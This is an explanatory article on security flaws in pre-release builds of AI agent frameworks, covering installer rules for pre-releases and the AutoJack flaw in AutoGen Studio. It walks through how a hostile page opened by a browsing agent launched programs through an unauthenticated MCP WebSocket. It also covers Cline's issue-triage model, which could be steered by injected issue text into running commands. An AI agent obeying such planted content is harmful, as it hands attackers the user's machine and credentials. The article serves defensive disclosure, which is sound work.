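# Security of AI agent frameworks before release: flaws in development builds, and how to find, fix and disclose them

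## How agent framework code reaches users before an official release

An agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools such as browsers, files and command lines, so that the model's output can lead to actions on a computer. Companies and volunteers develop many of these frameworks in public repositories, where anyone can read the unfinished code and usually run it. People may therefore have a version of a framework before its official release, and that version can contain security flaws that no official release has. Who is exposed to such a flaw depends on how the code reaches users.

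For example, when a user asks an agent to read a conference's web page and put the submission deadline in a calendar, the framework sends the request to a language model with a description of the available tools. The model outputs structured text that names the browser tool and the page's address. The framework opens the page and sends its text back to the model, which then outputs a call to the calendar tool with the date filled in. The framework runs that too. The model only produces text, so the framework performs every action on the machine, with whatever permissions the user gave it. A stranger wrote the web page, and its text could affect which tool call the model outputs next. A missing check in the framework's code can therefore open the user's files and accounts to other people.

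### From a contributor's branch to a stable release

Gemini CLI, Google's open-source command-line agent, is a convenient example because Google documents its release schedule in detail. According to Google's *Preview release* (2026), Antigravity CLI replaced Gemini CLI for unpaid and Google One users in June 2026. Google was still publishing new Gemini CLI builds in October.

A contributor makes a code change on a branch, a separate line of development, and then opens a pull request asking the maintainers to merge it into the main branch, where changes collect for the next release. If the repository is public, anyone can run the code before a maintainer approves it. The developer Simon Willison points out that GitHub offers every branch, tag and commit as a downloadable archive, and that pip, the standard Python installer, can install a Python package directly from an archive's URL. According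 to pip's *VCS Support*, pip can also fetch a pull request's code by its number.

Source-only code is code in a public repository that nobody has packaged in a build. It remains source-only after the maintainers merge it into the main branch, but more people are then likely to run it. Some are contributors. Others want a feature early, and Google's *Gemini CLI installation, execution, and releases* gives them a single command for running the tool directly from the main branch.

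The JavaScript installer, npm, has recently made this route harder to take by accident. Version 12, released in July 2026, no longer fetches dependencies (other packages that a program needs in order to run) from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses unless the user allows it, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). GitHub made the change because a dependency from Git could include a configuration file that replaced the Git program, and so run arbitrary code even if the user had switched off install scripts, according to its *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026).

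The next stage is a pre-release package, a downloadable build that the developers mark as unfinished. They publish it on a package index, a public service from which installers fetch packages, such as PyPI for Python or the npm registry for JavaScript. According to Google's *Gemini CLI releases*, an automated process publishes the current main branch as a "nightly" build each day at 00:00 UTC. Every Tuesday, the newest nightly becomes the "preview" build, and the previous week's preview becomes the stable release, the version for general use.

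On that schedule, a change merged on Wednesday 7 October 2026 would have reached nightly users at midnight, preview users on Tuesday 13 October in version 0.65.0-preview.0, and everyone else on 20 October if nothing held it up. For thirteen days, anyone could have run the change by requesting a pre-release build, while people who installed the tool in the ordinary way would not have had it. Gemini CLI releases quickly, and the interval can be much longer in a project that publishes a stable release every few months or has stopped publishing them.

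Google warns that preview builds are not fully vetted and tells nightly users to assume that validations are still pending. The stable release has had more use and more checking. Google's *Release confidence strategy* requires maintainers to work with each preview for at least a week. A release manager then goes through a manual checklist: sign in, ask a question, change a setting, and have the agent create a file. These steps check that the program works but don't include any attempt to attack it.

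In May, GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) introduced staged publishing. If a project opts in, an uploaded build waits in a queue, and nobody can install it from the registry until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. This mainly helps stop someone with a stolen publishing credential from releasing a build, but it also gives maintainers a last chance to check a build before it becomes public.

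An early build can come from source-only code or a pre-release package. Getting source-only code takes a deliberate step, such as copying the repository or giving pip its address. A pre-release package is in the same index as the stable releases, under the same name, and a rule in the installer keeps most users from getting it.

### Which build an installer picks

For Python, that rule depends on the version number. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Version specifiers*, the official specification, orders the builds of version 1.0 from oldest to newest: 1.0.dev1 (development), 1.0a1 (alpha), 1.0b1 (beta), 1.0rc1 (release candidate), 1.0 (final). "Preview" is an accepted spelling of "rc". Every build before the final one counts as a pre-release. The specification's editors made it explicit in May 2025 that this includes development builds.

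An installer should normally ignore pre-releases. pip's *User Guide* says pip will install one only if the request contains a pre-release version, the user switches pre-releases on, or no stable version satisfies the request. Suppose an invented framework, exampleagent, has four builds on PyPI, numbered 0.9.4, 1.0.dev3, 1.0a1 and 1.0rc1.

| Request to pip | Build installed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
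| `exampleagent` | 0.9.4 | A stable version satisfies the request |
| `--pre exampleagent` | 1.0rc1 | The user switched pre-releases on, and this is the newest |
| `exampleagent==1.0.dev3` | 1.0.dev3 | The user pinned this exact build |
| `exampleagent>=0.9.dev0` | 1.0rc1 | The "dev" in the request admits all pre-releases of the package |
| `exampleagent>0.9.4` | 1.0rc1 (pip 26.0 or later) | No stable version is newer than 0.9.4 |
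| `exampleagent>=1.0` | None | 1.0rc1 comes before 1.0 in the order |

Pip can install a pre-release for a user who did not mean to ask for one. Someone who writes `>=0.9.dev0` may only have meant to set a generous lower limit, and someone who asks for anything newer than 0.9.4 has not mentioned pre-releases at all. The second case is new in practice, because it depends on a correction to packaging, the library pip uses to compare version numbers, that went into pip 26.0 in January 2026. The *Announcement* of packaging 26.0rc1, a test version of the library, calls the old behaviour a long-standing bug and gives two examples (Damian, 2026). A request for `packaging > 25` failed in pip 25.3 because the only newer build was the release candidate, which pip would install with the corrected library. A user who asks for version 2 or later of the database library SQLAlchemy, but excludes the whole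 2.0 series, now gets the beta 2.1.0b1.

By default, pip avoids pre-releases only when a suitable stable version exists. If a young framework has published only alphas, anyone who runs the plain install command gets an alpha. This was always the intended behavior under the specification.

Dependencies make the exposure harder to see. If a framework requires `otherlibrary>=2.0b1`, anyone who installs the framework may get a pre-release of that library without typing anything unusual. The `--pre` switch applies to every package in the installation, so a user who wants one early build can also get early builds of its dependencies. *What's new in pip 26.0* (ichard26, 2026) describes finer controls added in that version. The `--all-releases` option can allow pre-releases of a single named package, and `--only-final` can block them for one package or for all.

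Users can also keep a pre-release by not upgrading. Under the specification, installers should accept a pre-release that is already installed, and pip's install command generally leaves an existing version in place unless the user asks for an upgrade. A developer who tried a release candidate in spring may still be running it in autumn.

uv, a newer Python installer from the company Astral, has nearly the same default. It turns to pre-releases only after it has rejected every stable candidate, according to Astral's *Resolution*, and it too has a setting that forbids them entirely.

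npm works differently. It attaches named tags to versions, and a plain install fetches whichever version has the tag `latest`. Some projects use `next` for the upcoming version, and `beta`, `dev` and `canary` are common too, but npm's documentation says that no tag other than `latest` has any special meaning to the installer. A user who wants Gemini CLI's preview build asks for `@google/gemini-cli@preview`. In October 2026 that request fetched 0.65.0-preview.0, while the same name without a tag fetched the current stable release.

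On npm, protection from unfinished builds depends on how maintainers tag them. The publish command tags a new version `latest` unless the maintainer names another tag, so for years a maintainer who published a beta and forgot the tag gave it to everyone who ran a plain install. Since npm 11.0.0, released in December 2024, the command has required an explicit tag for any pre-release version, according to the release notes in Snyk's *Releases*. A maintainer can still choose the wrong tag. Maintainers can also move a tag without uploading anything, so a plain `npm install` can fetch a different version later the same day even if nobody has published a new one. Google's preferred way of withdrawing a bad Gemini CLI release is to point the tag at an older version.

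### What "released" can mean

The statement that a flaw "was never released" can mean several things, partly because projects use the word "release" differently. The Python specification calls every numbered build a release of some kind, so 1.0.dev3 is a "developmental release". Google likewise lists nightly as one of three release channels. *Nightly builds*, a page from the mobile app toolkit Apache Cordova, opens by stating that nightly builds "are not official releases", but a few lines later it introduces the packages that "are being released as a part of the nightly builds".

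Version numbers below 1.0 add to the confusion. Under semantic versioning, a widely used numbering convention, a leading zero means that the software is in initial development and anything may change. Installers such as pip nevertheless treat 0.9.4 as a final release, just like 9.4, because it has no dev, alpha, beta or rc suffix. Many projects also use 0.x numbers for software they recommend for general use. Google's *Gemini CLI release notes*, for example, recommend the stable channel, which was at 0.54.0 in August 2026. Other 0.x software is not ready for production. Microsoft's *AutoGen Studio* gives a plain install command for the tool, which had reached dev38 on the way to version 0.4.0, but the same page says it is "not meant to be a production-ready app". Users have to read a project's own description to find out whether a 0.x build is finished.

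A project can announce a release on its GitHub page, upload a package to an index, or do both, so the two records may not match. For example, Google's manual release process for Gemini CLI has an option to skip the GitHub release and publish only to npm, and anyone who checked only the GitHub page would miss such a build.

Finally, some projects tell people to install from source. Anyone who does runs the main branch as it stood that day, and may reasonably think it is the current version. Even careful documentation can leave it unclear which code a command runs. According to Google's installation page, its one-line GitHub command runs the main branch, but according to its page on the release process, the same command downloads a file attached to a GitHub release. The main branch would be source-only code and the file a published build, and the two could differ by two weeks of changes.

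A statement about a flaw is more useful when it specifies the kind of build it covers. For example, readers can check the claim "No stable release contains the flaw" against the package index. That claim doesn't cover pre-release packages or copies of the main branch, which need separate checks.

### The vocabulary of disclosure

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its owner has not permitted. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a vulnerability privately to the maintainers and agreeing with them when to make it public, so that a remedy can be ready by then. The public notice, called a security advisory, names the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy.

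A CVE identifier labels an entry in the international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. It consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number, and only authorised organisations can assign one. For instance, the *Announcement* (2026) of pip 26.2 lists CVE-2026-13346 for an error in which pip decoded part of a web address twice.

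Advisories identify software by version number. This works well for stable releases and pre-release packages, which each have their own number, but less well for code available only as source. Python's rules keep the commit hash, which identifies an exact state of a repository, out of the public version number, so copies of a main branch from before and after a fix can report the same version. pip uses that version to decide whether to replace an installed copy, so a user who installs again from the fixed branch may keep the flawed copy unless they add `--upgrade`.

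## A worked case: the AutoJack flaw in AutoGen Studio

AutoGen Studio is a web interface for designing and testing AI agents, built on AutoGen, Microsoft Research's framework for multi-agent systems. In June 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described a chain of weaknesses in AutoGen Studio and named it AutoJack. If an agent on a developer's computer opened a hostile web page, the page could make AutoGen Studio run a program chosen by the attacker on that computer. The flaw was in the main branch and two pre-release packages, but never in the stable release.

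### AutoGen Studio and its MCP connection

Microsoft built AutoGen Studio for people who want to prototype and debug agent workflows quickly without writing code. A user drags agents and tools into a workflow, then runs it on a task in a test area called the playground. In the project's README file, Microsoft calls AutoGen Studio a research prototype and says it lacks some protections, such as rigorous tests against jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and controls that limit a model to the data its user may see. Microsoft tells developers who want a production application to build it on the AutoGen framework and add login and other security features themselves.

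By default, AutoGen Studio listens on localhost (127.0.0.1), the address a computer uses for itself. A service that listens only on localhost accepts connections from programs on the same machine but not from other computers. Developers often give such services little other protection because they expect to be the only people who can use them.

During development, the project added support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent. Some MCP servers are on the internet, but many run on the user's machine, where the agent framework starts them by running a command. A web page can't start a program by itself, so AutoGen Studio's interface sent the request to the AutoGen Studio process over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that the page and the server can both send messages at any time.

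This feature was therefore meant to run commands, so its safety depended on who could open the WebSocket and which commands they could request.

### The three weaknesses

Browsers have traditionally let a page from any website try to open a WebSocket to any address, including localhost. The server decides which connections to accept, usually by checking the Origin header, in which the browser identifies the site the page came from. According to Microsoft, AutoGen Studio's MCP WebSocket accepted only two origins, localhost and 127.0.0.1. This check would protect a developer who opened a hostile site in an ordinary browser, because the header would identify that site. Microsoft argues that the check fails for an agent because the agent's browser runs on the same machine and so counts as local. This is the first weakness, but Microsoft's explanation has a problem, discussed below.

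The second weakness was in the login layer. AutoGen Studio could require users to sign in through GitHub, Microsoft or Google's Firebase service, or it could run with no login. Middleware checked each request before passing it to a handler, the function that deals with requests to a particular path, but it skipped every path that began with `/api/ws` or `/api/mcp`. According to a comment in the code, the handlers for those paths should do their own checks. The checks were left to the handlers because this kind of middleware can't vet the opening of a WebSocket the way it vets an ordinary web request. But the MCP handler had no login check.

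A developer could turn on GitHub login, see that the rest of the interface now required it, and still have an MCP WebSocket open to anyone who could reach it. Reviewers could easily have missed the mistake, because the middleware had a comment indicating that the check was done elsewhere, and someone reading the handler might assume the middleware had already done it.

The third weakness was that the handler then ran whatever program the request specified, without checking that it was an MCP server. The address of the WebSocket request contained a description of an MCP server, including the program to run and its arguments. The description was in base64, an encoding that anyone can read or write. The handler decoded it and started the program. Microsoft gives the Windows calculator as one program it would have accepted, along with PowerShell and Bash, command shells through which a caller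 can do almost anything the user can. The calculator can't answer MCP messages, but it would still have run, because AutoGen Studio had to start the program before exchanging messages with it.

The attack that Microsoft describes needed all three weaknesses. An effective origin check would have refused a page from an outside site. A login check in the handler would have stopped the page because it had no credential. A list of approved programs would have let the page connect but not choose what to run. However, the login check would have helped only developers who had turned login on. With login off, AutoGen Studio's other requests were just as open, so it made no difference that the login check skipped the MCP paths.

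### From the web page to the calculator

Microsoft's researchers wrote two small demonstration programs. The first served a hostile web page that contained little except a script. The second was a "Web Content Summarizer", a simple tool of the kind a developer might build with AutoGen. The user pasted in a web address, and the summarizer told MultimodalWebSurfer, AutoGen's ready-made browsing agent, to browse the page and summarize it. The agent used a headless browser, which runs without a visible window. The summarizer was separate from AutoGen Studio, which only had to be running on the same machine.

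The developer starts AutoGen Studio on port 8081, opens the summarizer and submits the address of the hostile page. The agent opens the page in its headless browser, which runs the page's script, as it would for any page. The script opens a WebSocket to AutoGen Studio's MCP path on localhost, using an address that contains an encoded request to launch the calculator. The middleware skips this path. The handler decodes the request and runs the command it contains, and the calculator appears on the developer's desktop within seconds. It runs with the permissions of the developer's account because AutoGen Studio launched it, rather than the agent or the agent's browser.

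Security researchers often use the calculator as a harmless stand-in for whatever a real attacker would run. The security company Penligent points out that on a developer's machine, an attacker might reach source code, login keys for other computers, and cloud credentials.

The attacker only needed to get the page opened. The language model produced the tool call that opened it, as the user had asked, and the page's script did everything else. Penligent therefore treats AutoJack as a failure of the boundaries between programs more than a failure of the model's reasoning. By contrast, an attacker exploiting CVE-2026-25592, a flaw in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel framework, had to influence the model's output, which supplied the path of a file to write.

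A model that is good at spotting hostile instructions would therefore give limited protection. If an attacker hid an instruction in a news site comment to steer the agent to the malicious page, a filter could catch it. Microsoft says its own filter, Prompt Shields, can help at this stage but does not intercept the script that runs afterwards. In the demonstration, the user submitted the page's address directly, so there was no hostile instruction for a filter to catch.

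The script also had to specify the right port, a number that identifies one service on a machine. Microsoft's account of AutoJack gives 8081 as AutoGen Studio's default. The README gives 8080, but its suggested start command uses 8081. An attacker could have tried both.

Microsoft presented AutoJack as research and reported no exploitation in the wild, according to the security news site The Hacker News. This is weak evidence that no attack took place, because Microsoft's post doesn't describe any search for past attacks. The post gives customers queries for finding traces on their own machines, such as AutoGen Studio starting a command shell. The query for the WebSocket connection works best with a sensor that can detect connections within a single machine, which many organizations may not have.

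### Whether the origin check worked

Microsoft's explanation of the first weakness seems inconsistent with how browsers behave. Microsoft argues that anything the agent's browser loads "inherits the localhost identity" and therefore passes the check. But a browser, headless or not, sets the Origin header according to the page it has loaded, whichever machine it runs on. This is why Origin checks are useful to local services, and the Model Context Protocol documentation recommends them to protect local MCP servers from hostile pages. If the agent opened a page from attacker.example, the header should have named attacker.example, and a working check should have refused the connection. Microsoft itself writes, in the same passage as the localhost claim, that the origin is whatever the agent navigated to.

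Perhaps nothing enforced the list of allowed origins. The handler code that Microsoft published reads the request and starts the program without checking the origin. Microsoft also files the weakness under "Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets", a category in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. That label fits a missing check better than one that an agent passed. But the published code is abridged, so the check may have been in a part that Microsoft left out.

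A program can easily contain a list of allowed origins that blocks nothing. Many web servers have such a list for cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), which tells browsers which other sites may read a server's replies. Browsers don't apply CORS to WebSockets, so a list written for it would not have protected the MCP connection. The documentation for *validate_origin*, a function in Materialize's MCP server, warns of a similar problem. That server's CORS component only controls headers in the reply, so the developers had to write a separate check that refuses requests.

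Another possibility is that the researchers served the hostile page from their own machine. Microsoft gives the page's address as the placeholder attacker.example and describes the demonstration as a "controlled local proof of concept" on a single workstation. A page served from localhost would have had a localhost origin and might have passed a real check.

An origin includes the port number unless the port is the standard one, and the two entries in Microsoft's list have no port. If AutoGen Studio had required an exact match with those entries, it would have rejected connections from its own interface on port 8081. A working check must therefore have ignored the port or compared only the beginning of the origin. Either way, a test page on another local port would have passed. Comparing only the beginning would also have allowed an outside site with a name such as localhost.attacker.example.

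Microsoft's argument is sound for agents that connect without a browser, because an origin check can't stop them. The post mentions tools that let an agent execute code, and such code can open a WebSocket directly. Energistics' *4.3.3 Origin Header* (2016), part of a data-exchange standard for the oil and gas industry, warns that such programs can put any value in the header. They can also leave it out, and the Model Context Protocol toolkit accepts requests without an Origin header because clients other than browsers don't send one. But the argument doesn't explain the demonstration, which relied on a script in a browser. An attacker who can already run code on the machine also has less need of AutoGen Studio.

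The published accounts do not establish whether the code checked the request's origin. The Hacker News downloaded the two pre-release packages and confirmed that the handler took its command from the request and did not authenticate the caller, but its article does not mention whether there was an origin check. The complete handler from before the fix would answer the question. If that code is unavailable, the Origin value the test page sent would help.

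The answer affects who was at risk. If nothing enforced the list, an attacker didn't need an agent, because a hostile page in an ordinary browser tab could have started programs through AutoGen Studio. If the check worked and the test page was local, the same attack from a page on the internet would probably have failed, and the demonstration makes the flaw look more dangerous than it was. The evidence for the second and third weaknesses is stronger, because Microsoft's account and The Hacker News's inspection agree on both.

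### Localhost and the confused deputy

Microsoft describes the hijacked agent as a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its authority on someone else's behalf. A web page isn't allowed to start programs on a visitor's computer, but AutoGen Studio was, because it ran under the developer's account and was designed to start MCP servers. The page sent a request in the format used by AutoGen Studio's own interface, and AutoGen Studio carried it out.

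In Microsoft's version, the agent is the deputy because it carries the attack from the internet to the machine. AutoGen Studio fits the description at least as well, because it had the authority to start programs. The agent's browser only let the script run on the right machine, where it could reach a service that the attacker could not contact directly.

Both programs worked as written, but AutoGen Studio had no way to identify whose request it was carrying out. A localhost connection shows that the program at the other end is on the same machine, but not who gave that program its instructions. This matters a lot with a browser, which routinely runs code written by strangers.

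Other local tools have had similar flaws that did not involve an agent. GitLab's *GHSA-w3hv-x4fp-6h6j* (2026) describes one in Grackle, whose server checked that a user was logged in but not where a WebSocket connection came from. Browsers can attach a user's login cookie to a connection automatically, so a hostile page might have been able to use the developer's session and receive its output. Grackle's server was vulnerable even though it had the login check that AutoGen Studio's MCP handler lacked, because the cookie could identify the user without showing that the user had made the request.

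Penligent lists two cases that are closer to AutoJack. Before version 0.14.1, MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers, started MCP commands for unauthenticated callers (CVE-2025-49596). The official MCP toolkit for Go accepted requests from web pages on other sites without checking their origin (CVE-2026-33252). If a local server built with the toolkit had no login, any website the user visited could potentially have made the server run its tools.

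Trusting localhost was therefore already a mistake before agents could browse. Agents make it more dangerous, partly because nobody may be watching the pages they open. An agent may also follow a link because of text a stranger wrote, whereas a person usually decides which sites to visit. Agent developers are also likely to run a browsing agent and a tool such as AutoGen Studio on the same machine at the same time. Microsoft expects to find the same combination elsewhere, with an agent opening arbitrary web pages on a machine where a powerful local service is protected only by an assumption about localhost or origins.

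### What the fix changed

Victor Dibia, one of AutoGen Studio's developers, wrote the fix, which is AutoGen commit b047730 from March 2026. The commit title mentions both hardening the MCP WebSocket and an unrelated change to another feature.

According to Microsoft, AutoGen Studio now starts an MCP server in two steps. The interface first sends the server's description in an ordinary web request, and AutoGen Studio stores it under a unique identifier. The interface then opens the WebSocket and supplies only the identifier. The handler looks up the description, removes it from the store so that the identifier works only once, and starts the program. If it doesn't recognize the identifier, it closes the connection. A page can no longer put a command in the WebSocket's address.

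The developers also removed the MCP paths from the list that the login middleware skips. The middleware can't vet the opening of a WebSocket in the ordinary way, but it can vet the web request that now delivers the command. A caller has to pass the login check to store a command, and the WebSocket runs only stored commands. The skip list still contains `/api/ws` and `/api/maker`, so the handlers for those paths must still do their own checks.

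Some later summaries of AutoJack say that the fix also added an allowlist, a list of the only programs that AutoGen Studio may start. Neither Microsoft's list of changes nor The Hacker News's description of the fix mentions one. Both recommend allowlists in their general advice to developers, which may be where the idea came from. A separate change two weeks later could have added to the confusion. According to its title in Microsoft's repository, it restricts the loading of some Python components to "trusted namespaces". That is a kind of allowlist, but the title doesn't mention the programs that AutoGen Studio may start as MCP servers. The full text of the fix commit would settle the matter, but until someone has checked it, there is no good reason to assume that the allowlist exists.

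Without an allowlist, a caller who passes the login check can still name any program. This is reasonable for a logged-in developer trying out a new MCP server. It matters more if the developer has turned login off, because then anyone who can send the first request can store a command. Browsers normally make this hard for a page from an outside site, because they restrict what it can send to another site and stop it from reading the reply, including any identifier in it. Those restrictions apply only to browsers, so, judging by Microsoft's description, an agent that can execute code on the same machine could still complete both steps and start a program through AutoGen Studio.

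## Why early builds and official releases carry different flaws

AutoJack affected only early builds of AutoGen Studio, because the developers added the MCP connection before its login check and the stable release did not include the connection. Many differences between builds come from this kind of timing. Others arise when developers choose what goes into a package, or when an attacker interferes with the system that builds and delivers it. The official release is sometimes the more dangerous build.

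### Code copied at different times

Stable releases and early builds are copies of the code from different moments, though a stable release sometimes includes a few later fixes. If developers introduce a flaw after one release and remove it before the next, only early builds will have it.

New features are especially likely to have flaws in early builds because developers often get a feature working first, then add the login check, input limits and error handling in separate changes. Anyone who copies the main branch between those changes gets a working feature that lacks some or all of these protections.

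Google nearly released a flaw of this kind in Android. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) describes a flaw in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library, that made it write past the end of a block of memory. Android's memory allocator surrounds some blocks with guard pages, which no program may access, so the flaw caused a crash instead of silently corrupting data. The guard pages made the flaw impossible to exploit on phones with that allocator and helped the developers find it, although the crash reports did not show the cause clearly. The developers fixed the flaw before any public release but still gave it a CVE identifier to track the patch through Android's release channels.

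The flaw stayed out of the release only because the developers found it in time. If nobody finds a flaw before the release date, it ends up in both the early builds and the official release. For example, a flaw in Google's Agent Development Kit affected both the alpha and stable lines.

### Default settings and package contents

Two builds with the same code can differ in how exposed they are if their default settings differ. In its account of AutoJack, Microsoft (2026) describes AutoGen Studio's defaults as "tuned for ease of iteration rather than hardened deployment". A developer who restarts a tool dozens of times a day doesn't want to log in each time, so the login is off by default. If the project turns it on for the release, only the early build is open to anyone who can reach it.

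Projects don't always make that change, since new users like convenience too. Langflow, an open-source platform for building AI agents and workflows, logs users in automatically by default. BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours* advises people who run it to turn that setting off.

The developers also decide which files go into a package. A repository may contain tests, examples and half-finished modules that the packaging settings leave out, and a flaw in one of those files affects only people who run a copy of the repository. Microsoft checked the stable release of AutoGen Studio, 0.4.2.2, and found that it had no file for the MCP connection and that none of its 55 Python files mentioned the connection's path. The release probably predated the file, rather than the developers having held it back, because the main branch had reached version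 0.7.2 by then. Either way, attackers can't exploit the file in a release that lacks it, but that protection ends once a later release includes it.

Developers can also publish unfinished code as a release by mistake. The maintainers of django-cast, an add-on for the Django web framework, did this when they published version 0.2.63 from the branch where they had started work after the previous release. They then yanked it (marked it on PyPI so that installers skip it unless a user asks for that exact version) and told users to install 0.2.62 instead.

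The maintainers' note does not mention any security flaw in 0.2.63, but the same accident could easily expose users to one. Because 0.2.63 has no pre-release suffix, a plain install command would have fetched it. Yanking a release does not protect people who have already installed it. If a project has told users that a known flaw on its main branch is not in any stable release, one mistaken upload can make that statement false.

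### When the official release is the more dangerous build

Fixes usually reach the main branch first, so for a while the newest early build may be the only one that includes them. Google says it will patch both the preview and stable channels of Gemini CLI as needed. A project with fewer maintainers may fix the main branch and leave the stable release unpatched until the next one is due.

In February 2026 the security researcher Aviral Srivastava reported a flaw in Langflow that let anyone who could reach a server run code on it without logging in. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) lists all versions up to 1.8.1 as affected and the development version 1.9.0.dev8 as fixed. The release notes for the next official release, 1.8.2, mentioned a fix, and both the US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's advisory database listed that release as patched. But the maintainers'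 own advisory gave 1.9.0, which they had not released, as the first fixed version.

Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) investigated the contradiction for the security company JFrog in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*. They read the changes in 1.8.2 and could not find the fix. They also ran a publicly available attack against two copies of 1.8.2, one from PyPI and one from the official Docker image (the program bundled with everything it needs to run). The attack worked on both copies but failed against a nightly build, 1.9.0.dev18. Because attackers were already exploiting the flaw, the researchers recommended that users uninstall Langflow and install the nightly package.

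This was good advice for anyone who had to keep Langflow running. The researchers tested the nightly build against only one attack, so it could have had new flaws, but an unreported flaw is usually less urgent than one attackers are already using.

Sometimes users can't install a fix as a package. When Microsoft published its account of AutoJack in June, about three months after the fix, it did not name any package that contained both the MCP connection and the fix. It told developers who wanted the MCP connection to build AutoGen Studio from the main branch.

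An attacker can also add malicious code only to the release files, as happened in 2024 to xz Utils, a set of compression tools for Linux. Many other programs use its library, liblzma, including some versions of the SSH server, which handles remote logins. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor, hidden code that appeared to allow unauthorized access.

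Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. A line in a build script extracted this code and inserted it into liblzma, but that line was only in the release archives that a maintainer using the name Jia Tan had prepared and signed. According to Larhzu (2024), another xz maintainer, the disguised files were harmless without it. A developer who built xz from the repository therefore got a clean library, while a Linux distribution that built its package from the official archive could get the backdoor.

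The backdoored versions of xz were official releases, but few users of stable Linux distributions received them, because distributions try new versions of their components in their own development builds first. Freund found that the distributions that had adopted the new xz had mostly done so in pre-release versions. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-3094* lists Fedora 41 and Fedora Rawhide, both in development at the time, but no version of the company's commercial Linux. Red Hat also urged people testing the Fedora 40 beta to return to an older xz as a precaution.

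Freund found the backdoor because he was running Debian's development version and noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time. In one of his measurements, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. If nobody had been using the development versions, the backdoor might have reached the stable versions.

### The build pipeline

A build pipeline automatically assembles a project's packages, fetches their dependencies and uploads the packages with the project's credentials. An attacker who interferes with the pipeline, or with the dependencies that installers fetch afterwards, can change what users receive without touching the project's source code. Nightly builds are an attractive target because they go out every day, often without anyone approving each one.

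PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, publishes its nightly builds on its own package index. In December 2022, those builds depended on torchtriton, a package on the same index. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. According to PyTorch, PyPI took precedence, so pip installed the malicious package instead of the real one. This affected people who installed the Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December.

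The malicious package collected environment variables, which often contain access keys, and files from the user's home directory, including keys for logging in to other computers. It sent them to an outside server. It ran only when a program loaded the triton component, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed it may have had no data stolen. The developers withdrew the affected nightly builds, renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder package on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

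The attack did not affect people who used PyTorch's stable packages. The attacker had not changed any of PyTorch's code, so even a careful review of the repository would not have revealed it.

In the Cline incident of February 2026, a weakness in the nightly pipeline put production packages at risk. Cline is an open-source coding agent, available as a code editor extension and a command-line tool. In December 2025, its developers set up a language model to automatically read every new GitHub issue (a bug report or request), and the model could also run commands. Anyone can post an issue, so a stranger could write one that led the model to run commands of the stranger's choice.

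According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), this process had few permissions, but it shared a store of temporary files with the process that published nightly builds. An attacker who tampered with those files could run code in the nightly process and steal its publishing credentials.

adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains why those credentials also gave access to production packages. The researcher, who had reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January, points out that the two marketplaces for editor extensions tie a credential to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under one identity. On npm, a credential can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for the nightly and production versions of its command-line tool. The production process did not use the shared files, but this was little protection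 when the nightly credentials could publish the same software.

Cline removed the automated process on 9 February, after the researcher made the problem public, and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm credential. On 17 February someone used the one that was still active to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool, which remained the current version for about eight hours. The only change, apart from the version number, was an instruction to install OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. Cline checked its editor extensions and found no unauthorized versions.

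Cline's account confirms that an outsider used an exposed credential to publish a production package, but does not explain how the outsider got the credential. It was most likely stolen through the nightly process. In nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February, adnanthekhan found signs of tampering but could not tell who was responsible.

PyTorch kept its nightly packages on a separate index. This left a name unclaimed on PyPI for the attacker to use, but it also kept the attack from reaching users of the stable release. Cline, by contrast, published both early and official builds in one npm package, so a credential for the less protected early build was enough to replace the official one.

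### Why a flaw costs more in an agent framework

Cline described OpenClaw as a legitimate project that posed no security risk to people who had received it unexpectedly. It contained no hidden malicious code and could do little harm unless someone started it. But OpenClaw can read files, run commands and use its owner's accounts, and its users have reported many security problems.

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about security problems and sorted them using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. They found 521 instances of 59 types, mostly access control failures, exposure of sensitive data, injection (in which a program treats someone's input as instructions) and unsafe code execution. Conventional software has all of these weaknesses too, but an attacker can gain more from them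 in an agent framework.

Agent frameworks routinely start other programs, so if a framework mishandles its input, that input can end up in a command that the computer runs. The same flaw in a program that only displays text may just garble the page.

The framework also needs credentials for the language model and for any email, calendar or cloud account the agent uses. One of the Reddit reports in the study by Akhond and colleagues shows how these can leak without an attacker. A user asks OpenClaw to debug a project on their computer. The agent reads configuration files that contain access keys, so the keys become part of the text the model processes and may appear in its answer. If the model runs on another company's servers, the keys have left the user's computer.

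An attacker can also reach the framework through material the agent opens, such as the web page in AutoJack or an issue in Cline's case. A missing check that would be hard to reach in an ordinary desktop program is therefore easier to reach in an agent framework.

Early builds often run on a developer's own computer, where an attacker might find login keys, as Penligent noted about AutoJack. If the developer can publish software, an attacker may be able to use those keys to reach everyone who installs it. Frameworks on servers have a similar problem. Engelberg and Ouzan warn that an attacker who takes over a Langflow server can move on to the surrounding infrastructure. BeyondMachines recommends replacing every key the platform uses, even after installing the fix.

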